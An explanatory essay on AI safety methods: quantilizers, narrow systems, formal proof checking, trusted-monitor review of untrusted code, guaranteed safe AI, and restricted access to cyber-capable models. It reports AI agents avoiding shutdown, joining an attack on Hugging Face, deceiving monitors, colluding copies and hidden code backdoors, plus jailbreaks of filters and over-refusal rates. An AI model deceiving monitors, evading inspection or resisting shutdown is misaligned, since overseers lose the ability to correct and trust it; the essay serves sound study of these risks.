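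A user could also easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could repeat this thousands of times. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had none, and it might pursue that goal by gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Bengio and colleagues identified this danger in 2025 and proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail on itself, to block answers that carry too much risk. But a company that owned the predictor, or a thief who copied it, could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties are needed as well.

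The 2026 paper treats the loop as an advantage. It proposes that if a system needs to act, its goals should be in ordinary code around the predictor, where people can inspect them more easily than goals buried in billions of numerical parameters, and that every action should pass the guardrail. But a readable goal can still have terrible consequences if pursued hard enough, and the paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work. Given Gwern's argument about speed, owners would have a strong incentive to build them.

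The remaining danger is that a truthful answer can help an attacker. A predictor that understands viruses could tell a terrorist which mutations would make one spread faster. The 2025 proposal is again to withhold any answer whose estimated risk is too high. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people who ask a certain question intends to cause a disaster, and that 1% of those would succeed with the answer. The risk per answer is then 1 in 10 million, which might easily pass the guardrail. If a million people ask, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. The guardrail would also need to limit the total risk, and even then an attacker could split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. The 2026 paper leaves misuse outside its guarantees. The design is meant to prevent loss of control, and the same predictor might make misuse worse.

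### Settling for a good plan

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) takes a different approach. Instead of removing a system's goal, she limits how hard it pursues the goal. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action it can find, which is how it ends up with the one appalling plan in a million. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Its makers choose a base distribution, which describes how often a trusted source, such as a competent human employee, would take each possible action.
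2. They choose a fraction q, such as 0.01.
3. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of ordinary behaviour.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the trusted source would choose it.

If the trusted source would take an action with probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability p/q at most, because it has concentrated all of its choices into a fraction q of the original ones. Adding up the harm from every action gives

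expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

The limit holds for any kind of harm, as long as no action is assigned negative harm, which could offset the harm from other actions. Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance or build them into the goal.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can be at most 100 times as harmful as ordinary behaviour. If an ordinary action causes a disaster 1 time in 100,000, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action is among the best 1%. If the disasters are spread evenly over good and bad actions, the risk stays at 1 in 100,000. If an ordinary employee would choose a plan 1 time in a million, the quantilizer would choose it at most 1 time in 10,000, even if the plan has the highest score.

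The benefit depends on how much the actions vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average improvement, measured in standard deviations, looks like this for different values of q.

| q | Average improvement over ordinary behaviour | Highest possible risk, if the ordinary risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
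| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 100 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds a smaller improvement than the step before. A cautious owner would therefore stop early, but one competing with others might not.

The guarantee is weak when ordinary behaviour is risky. If ordinary actions caused a disaster 1 time in 100, the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would only cap the risk of disaster at 100%, which is no protection. More than half of the OpenAI agents on the July message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so quantilizing their behaviour would guarantee nothing. Human behaviour is a better starting point for most tasks, but makers would have to estimate it from data, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate people can also learn to deceive.

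Quantilizers are also harder to make safe on long tasks. If a disaster requires ten unusual steps, and an employee would take each one 1 time in 100, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with q = 0.01 could take every one of them with certainty. Quantilizing over complete plans is much safer, because it could multiply the employee's chance of taking all ten steps by at most 100. But it would require a good model of how often people choose entire plans, and a system that stuck to its plan when circumstances changed.

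The method is also least useful for the most ambitious requests. If no competent scientist would write down a cure for Alzheimer's, the cure isn't in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can't choose it at any value of q. If a scientist would write one down 1 time in a billion, the quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, and expected harm could then be up to a billion times the ordinary level. A quantilizer is better suited to work that people already do safely and would like to do better, such as scheduling operations or writing routine software.

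### Narrow systems

People can also limit a system's subject matter. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many shapes as laboratories had determined in half a century.

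AlphaFold takes a list of amino acids and returns the positions of the atoms, with an estimate of its confidence in each part of the structure. It is far better at this than any person, but it can't write an email or make plans. Researchers can use it without worrying about its motives, and can test the most important predictions in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues think that even narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe enough if their makers restrict the agents' knowledge and abilities. But they warn that several narrow systems might work together in harmful ways.

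A narrow system can still be used to design weapons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with a drug-design model that normally avoided toxic molecules. They easily reversed its aim by rewarding toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers didn't make any of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than a formula.

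Narrow systems work best where there are plenty of examples and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had collected over decades, and anyone could compare its predictions with new experiments. Chess and Go have exact rules, so programs can generate their own practice games. Economic policy has few examples to learn from and no clear measure of success. Mathematics covers an enormous range of problems, but a computer can check formal proofs, so a narrow system trained only on mathematics might be able to find important proofs.

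Much of the benefit people hope for lies in combining such results. A protein's shape helps a chemist design a drug, but somebody still has to decide which disease to work on, make the drug, run the trials and persuade a regulator. Gwern's point about human delays applies here. If finding the protein's shape takes 5% of the time needed to develop a drug, a perfect and instant predictor saves 5%. A collection of narrow systems could save much more. If they did half the work instantly and people did the rest at the usual speed, a ten-year project would take five years, and no system would need abilities beyond its own task.

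## Can its work be used without trusting it?

Biologists can use AlphaFold without trusting it because they can test its predictions. The same approach could work for a general system whose motives nobody understands, as long as its answers are easier to check than to find.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In 2020 researchers found the two primes that multiply to make RSA-250, a 250-digit number. The calculation would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a laptop does in far less than a second. The check is equally reliable whether the two primes come from a mathematician or a hostile superintelligence.

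Some similar questions have no quick check. A driver who asks for a route through 50 cities that is shorter than 3,000 miles can check the answer by adding up the distances. If she asks for the shortest possible route, she would also need a proof that no shorter one exists.

Mathematics is the best case for using untrusted work, because a valid proof settles a question whoever wrote it. But long proofs are hard for people to check. When OpenAI tried its models on ten research problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Mathematicians increasingly use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

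### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, a Lean proof can show that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.

1. The author writes the claim in Lean: if m and n are even, so is m + n.
2. Because m and n are even, the proof can write m as a + a and n as b + b.
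3. The proof offers a + b as the number that makes m + n even.
4. It names the rules of arithmetic that turn (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b).
5. A small program called the kernel checks that each rule exists and applies at that point.

The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so an AI could have found the steps by guessing. Users have to trust the kernel but not the author.

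A dishonest author could still try to cheat by adding an axiom, such as the claim itself, which could then be proved in one line. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. A bug in the kernel would be more serious, and Lean has had bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

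### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, nearly all produced by a model it had not released. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each problem has one main result, that is about 156 confirmed and more than 200 unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many" proofs, with more to follow, but gave no number. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unconfirmed results could contain errors, and it has promised to correct them quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

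A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others. It found the problems in an internal audit (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Those 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection, but nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest.

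Human reviewers could not keep up. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant. Only one had a formal verification. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* reports that another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

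OpenAI had done better two months earlier by including a Lean certificate for every result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who trusts Lean can accept the results after studying only their formal statements.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, with no paper, so confidence in it rests almost entirely on software. The proof took about six weeks to find but only about a day to check.

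The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof in several separate ways. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

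Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every wider version mathematicians have proposed. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

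A file containing a valid proof could still be dangerous, because compiling Lean code can run programs hidden in it. The people who compiled Alpöge's files were trusting him and Claude not to have hidden anything harmful. The final checks avoided this risk by using an exported copy of the proof that could not run anything. The files hold about 239 million bytes, roughly 13,000 times as much text as the ten-page plan that an oracle might write. A very cautious user could have an isolated checker read the proof and report only one bit, "valid" or "invalid".

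This matters because the model behind the proof may not be trustworthy. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, according to an Axios report summarised by Daily Sabah. The same report described widespread doubts among Anthropic and OpenAI staff about the safety of their unreleased models, the most advanced of which reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. The proof would be just as valid if Claude had been trying to deceive Alpöge, but mathematicians who ask Claude to explain it in ordinary English will have to check the explanation themselves.

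### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm only the formal statement it is given. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about the points where a certain function equals zero. If somebody accidentally limited the formal statement to zeros whose real part is greater than 2, it would be true and easy to prove, because the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not help settle the actual hypothesis.

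In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its Aristotle system had solved problem 124 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for more than 30 years, and a proof checker confirmed the solution. But Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*. Aristotle had solved the easier version without that condition, and the answer to that version followed from a known result.

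The Riemann hypothesis was safer because its formal statement is short and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, a person has to read the statement closely, which gets harder as the subject becomes more specialised.

### Software

Programs are harder to check than proofs because people rarely write down everything they want from a program. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names, but tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The company can add a test that no names have disappeared, but it may also care about speed, privacy and what happens when a customer enters a name in Arabic.

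How much to rely on a test depends on the programs being tested. Suppose a set of tests passes every sound program and 1% of faulty ones.

| Share of the AI's programs that are sound | Share of accepted programs that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |

These figures assume that the faults are accidental. A system trying to get a harmful program accepted would look for faults the tests miss. If it always succeeded, the tests would pass all its faulty programs.

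People can also read the code, but AI now writes it much faster than they can read it. In July 2026 the makers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, used AI to rewrite it in the programming language Rust. The new version has 535,496 lines and took 11 days to write. A careful reviewer reads perhaps 300 lines an hour, so one person would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, to read it all once.

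A port is relatively easy to check, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Rust also rules out certain memory errors in every possible run of a program, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. Neither check would reliably find a backdoor that opens only when somebody enters a particular 64-bit code. Ten billion random tests would have about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of trying that code.

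Weak review can also slow later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but this advantage faded. Their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic checkers. Coding agents have since improved a great deal, which may have reduced faults per line but has also increased the number of lines.

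Reviewers can use their time better by having a weaker, trusted AI choose what they read. Suppose a stronger AI submits 1,000 changes a day and staff can inspect 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of inspecting any given sabotaged change, so if the stronger AI tried sabotage ten times, it would have an 82% chance of avoiding inspection every time. If the trusted AI ranked sabotaged changes among the 20 most suspicious half the time, that chance would fall to 0.1%. But if the trusted AI always missed a particular trick, the stronger AI could repeat it without raising its risk of inspection.

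Researchers at Redwood Research tested this approach in *AI Control* (2023). They instructed GPT-4 to hide backdoors in some of its programs, and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to find suspicious code. Their best methods were substantially safer than simple alternatives while keeping much of the benefit of using GPT-4. The approach needs a monitor that is capable enough to notice sabotage and weak enough to trust. Such a monitor will be harder to find as the AI it checks becomes more capable. Developers could instead use a second copy of the strong model, but it might share the first copy's blind spots or cooperate with it.

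### When the test is the danger

Nobody has a complete description of the human body, so no program can confirm that a new drug is safe, and somebody eventually has to take it. In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and arthritis, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill, although they survived. Doctors had given them the drug only minutes apart. Waiting a day after the first man would have spared the other five.

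Careful trials therefore limit the damage from accidental dangers, but they work less well against a designer who knows how the trial works. A hostile system could propose a drug that helps patients throughout a two-year trial and causes cancer after ten years. Regulators could extend the trial, but patients would then wait longer for safe drugs.

Testing an organism outdoors can amount to releasing it. In 1935 Australian officials brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they bred and spread across northern Australia, and now probably number more than 200 million. A test in a cage could have shown whether toads eat beetles, but not how far they would spread.

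Some policies are easier to test. In 1998 Mexico began paying poor families in 320 villages to keep their children in school and attend clinics, while 186 similar villages waited. Researchers could compare the two groups, and the government could have stopped the payments if they had done harm. No government can test a plan for a nuclear crisis this way. If an AI recommended such a plan, leaders would have to judge it by the AI's reasoning, and a persuasive AI might mislead them.

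### Guaranteed safe AI

If a trial is too dangerous, people could try to prove in advance that an action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a programme for doing this. The approach needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right. Because people can check the proof, they need not trust the AI.

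Take an AI that controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The figures here are simplified.

1. The world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers her blood sugar by at most 50 points, and that it falls by at most 10 points without insulin.
2. The safety specification requires her blood sugar to stay at 70 or above.
3. If her blood sugar is g, the verifier allows a dose of d units only when g − 10 − 50d ≥ 70.

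At a blood sugar of 230, the largest permitted dose is 3 units. The proof covers any controller, even a malicious one, because the verifier blocks every larger dose. But if the patient has just been running and each unit now lowers her blood sugar by 60 points, a dose of 3 units would take her down to 50, which is dangerously low. The proof would still be valid, because the error is in the world model.

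The specification also has a gap, because a controller that never gave insulin would satisfy it while her blood sugar rose to a harmful level. Her doctors could add an upper limit on blood sugar and allow for exercise. If they assumed that a unit might lower her blood sugar by as much as 80 points, the largest dose allowed at 230 would fall from 3 units to just under 2. She would be safer from low blood sugar but would often get less insulin than she needed.

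The verifier can also work with probabilities. In that case the total risk obeys a simple limit:

chance of harm ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of harm if the model is right

Suppose the verifier proves that the second probability is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model omits something important. The real-world guarantee is then only that the risk is at most about 1 in 100. Making the verifier a thousand times stricter would hardly improve that guarantee.

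Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the world, and that the most feared dangers involve systems far too complex to model. A verifier for a DNA-printing machine, for example, might need a model of what any possible sequence would do inside a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues rank models by quality, from unstated assumptions up to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. They also think that AI could help write models for experts to inspect, and that a specification could forbid particular harms without describing everything people value.

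The approach is most convincing where the relevant part of the world is simple. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues studied ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proved which instructions would prevent a collision under a model of how the aircraft move, and found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with their theorem. A few equations describe the motion of two aircraft well, and the goal of avoiding a collision is undisputed.

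Progress since 2024 has been greatest in writing proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Language models also drafted the proofs for Moon and Varshney's verified layer around an agent. That layer needed only a small world model, because its rules concern what the software does and not what happens afterwards.

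World models of medicine, ecology and politics have not improved nearly as fast. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to supply such models, but nobody has built it at full scale or shown that its probabilities would be accurate enough. An ordinary frontier model could already draft a detailed simulation of an epidemic, and experts could test it against past outbreaks, but those tests would be weak evidence that it was right about a virus that has never existed.

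## Does restricting who may use it prevent misuse?

Checking an AI's work does little to prevent misuse, because a thief can also use a hacking program that passes every test. Developers have turned instead to restricted access, which limits a system or its dangerous functions to approved users or uses.

### Using a model without having a copy

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) was an early proposal for a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The user sends a request over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer goes back. The user can't take the model apart, retrain it or pass it on, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Developers don't have these powers over an open-weight model, because they have published its trained parameters and anyone can run and alter it.

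When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a system with several parts. In July it added identity checks for personal accounts, according to Techzine.

1. A customer opens an account, and Anthropic may ask for government identification and biometric data.
2. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, screens each request for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities.
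3. If the classifier objects, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and the customer gets a notice.
4. Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.
5. Organisations that show they do legitimate security or medical work can use a version with some of the classifiers switched off.

### The releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build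 or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June.

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released one to the public as Fable 5, with the classifiers described above. Its existing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that access had widened from a handful of organisations to the public in less than three months.

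Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, produce a program that exploited one. Within days of the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter.

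OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while those controls were still in force. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a small group of partners, whom it identified to officials. The government was worried about security, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked for access to the model. According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, and by November it was selling a later model in the same line to any paying customer.

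In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale, which no earlier model had reached. OpenAI released Astra to customers in stages, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got its full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company rates that model Critical too and concedes that the tighter safeguards restrict some legitimate security research, according to TecAdmin.

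Anthropic released its current models, Fable 5.2 for everybody and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations, on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites the same danger as in April and adds biological weapons, but access is now much wider. Security professionals on any paid plan can apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Large business customers can run Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

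### What a head start buys

The case for giving a hacking tool to defenders first is that software already has flaws and somebody will find them. If the software's owners get the tool a few months before criminals do, they can repair the flaws in time. Whether this works depends on how soon attackers get an equivalent tool and how long repairs take.

Attackers are most likely to get a system this powerful through an open-weight model, since nobody can filter requests to it or withdraw it. Current estimates put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models overall, and four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Counting from 7 April, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. The lags are averages, so the real date could fall outside that range.

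Finding flaws took much less time than repairing them. By 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. People then had to confirm each finding, write to the maintainers and wait for a repair. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

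The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 repaired flaws of all severities by the same date. About three and a half months later VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202. Maintainers were repairing about 30 flaws a month, and 2,096 reported flaws were still waiting. At that rate they would need almost six years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true rate is probably higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

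The value of a head start depends heavily on how quickly owners make repairs. The next table assumes that they always take the same time to repair half of whatever remains.

| Time to repair half the flaws | Still open after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 45% |
| 2 years | 94% | 89% | 82% |

Companies that repair their own code can be near the top row. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker Claude model. After five months, maintainers of the open-source projects had repaired about 9% of the flaws reported to them, which puts them near the bottom row, though many of the reports were recent.

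After a flaw is repaired, users still have to install the new version. Attackers can learn from the repair where the old flaw was, so anyone who delays the update becomes an easier target. The head start Google gave cyber defenders looks too short for most of this. They got Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, and Google released it generally on 10 November, about two weeks later. Anthropic says an average serious flaw takes two weeks to patch.

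Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that defenders had an exclusive tool. He says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding its data. If he is right, attackers could already have been searching with comparable models in April. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with an older Claude model, but the comparison excluded other companies' models. Anthropic has better evidence that Mythos was ahead at carrying out attacks than at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

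By November, Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as good at cybersecurity tasks as Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model. In a company test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two are roughly level on its other cybersecurity tests. Restricting only Mythos would therefore achieve little, so Anthropic's filters and access levels now cover Opus and Sonnet as well.

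### Filters that miss and filters that overreach

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters to be cautious, and they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Malicious sessions are probably much rarer than that. If 1 session in 1,000 were malicious and the filters interrupted 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, then 49 of every 50 interruptions would affect harmless users.

Customers complained about the interruptions. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Fable 5.2 then cut blocks by a further 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security. If the figures are comparable,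 the filters now interrupt cybersecurity work about 16% as often as they did in August, and biology about 9% as often. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

The filters also miss things. Before the June launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The Amazon researchers then found their narrower method. Poireault reports that Anthropic says its new filter blocks that method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

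A filter that blocks 99% of attempts won't reliably stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 5% chance, and reaching 63% takes 20 accounts. Identity checks make those accounts harder to get. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

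Some attackers lie about their purpose. According to Mediasat, hackers in August 2026 told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies.

### What an AI can do without knowing who is asking

A clever enough AI might avoid the problem by giving advice that helps defenders but not attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, examined whether this is possible.

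In one model, an attacker and a defender compete, and whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. Both know what every combination of moves is worth, but finding the best strategy may be too hard for them. The AI can find it but can't tell the attacker from the defender, so both see the same advice and everything they need to understand it.

Suppose a guard can protect one of two buildings each night. A burglar can take $3 million from building A or $1 million from building B if the building is unguarded. The AI advises the guard to protect A on three nights in four, chosen at random. The average loss is then $750,000 a night whichever building the burglar attacks.

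The burglar reads the advice too, and sees that the two buildings are now equally good targets. He still needs a strategy of his own that the guard can't exploit, which means making her expected loss the same whichever building she protects. If he attacks A with probability q, she loses (1 − q) × $1 million on average when she protects A and q × $3 million when she protects B. He sets the two equal:

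1 − q = 3q

He should therefore attack A one night in four. Anyone could solve this small case without help. With thousands of buildings, finding either strategy from scratch may be too hard for both sides, but he could still derive his strategy from hers just by solving a set of linear equations.

The main theorem covers almost all contests of this kind. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can solve, and can also solve linear equations and problems of similar difficulty. An AI then cannot have all of these properties together:

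- It gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy in every contest.
- In at least one contest, it leaves the attacker without enough information to work out his.
- It gives both of them the same advice.

So an AI that can't tell its users apart and always helps defenders fully also gives every attacker what he needs to play his best. An AI can treat all users alike, help defenders fully, or avoid giving attackers this help, and it can combine any two of these, provided the attacker could not have worked out his strategy alone. That condition depends on a widely held but unproved conjecture about which calculations are inherently slow. Fable gives up full helpfulness by withholding its best answers on dangerous subjects. With Mythos, Anthropic decides who gets the advice, so users are not treated equally. Mattsson and colleagues mention this kind of screening as a way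 to avoid the conflict.

The theorem doesn't show that public advice leaves a defender worse off. A guard who follows the advice loses at most $750,000 a night on average, no matter how much the burglar knows. The burglar gains a strategy that earns him at least that much against any guard, including one who never asked for advice. In software, the most likely victims would be owners who never act on the warnings. The theorem also rules out only perfect helpfulness, so it allows for an AI that helps defenders in most contests and stays silent in the dangerous ones.

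In a second model, the AI knows a fact that the others don't. A defender and an attacker search for treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places, and they split it if both find it. A private tip from the AI raises the defender's average share from a half to three quarters, while a public tip leaves it at a half. But some facts are useful only to defenders. In another example, the AI raises the defender's average from a half to three quarters by publicly announcing only the facts that the attacker can't use. Advice to keep backups is a practical case.

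Even an honest AI that wants to help can do harm by what it leaves out. Suppose defenders are equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publish proof that a strong one is strong. Attackers then leave the strong ones alone, conclude that the rest are weak, and launch major attacks on them. In Mattsson and colleagues' numerical example, the defender's average result falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

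### Impostors and thieves

Screening users prevents misuse only if attackers can't pass as defenders. Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker will keep pretending as long as the advice is worth the trouble. A petty criminal is unlikely to set up a security firm to get access to Mythos, but an intelligence service could easily do so, or recruit somebody who already works at an approved company.

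Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's system.

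Each approved organisation gives outsiders another possible way to gain access. If each had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. An intruder using someone else's account still depends on the company's servers, so the company can cut off access once it notices.

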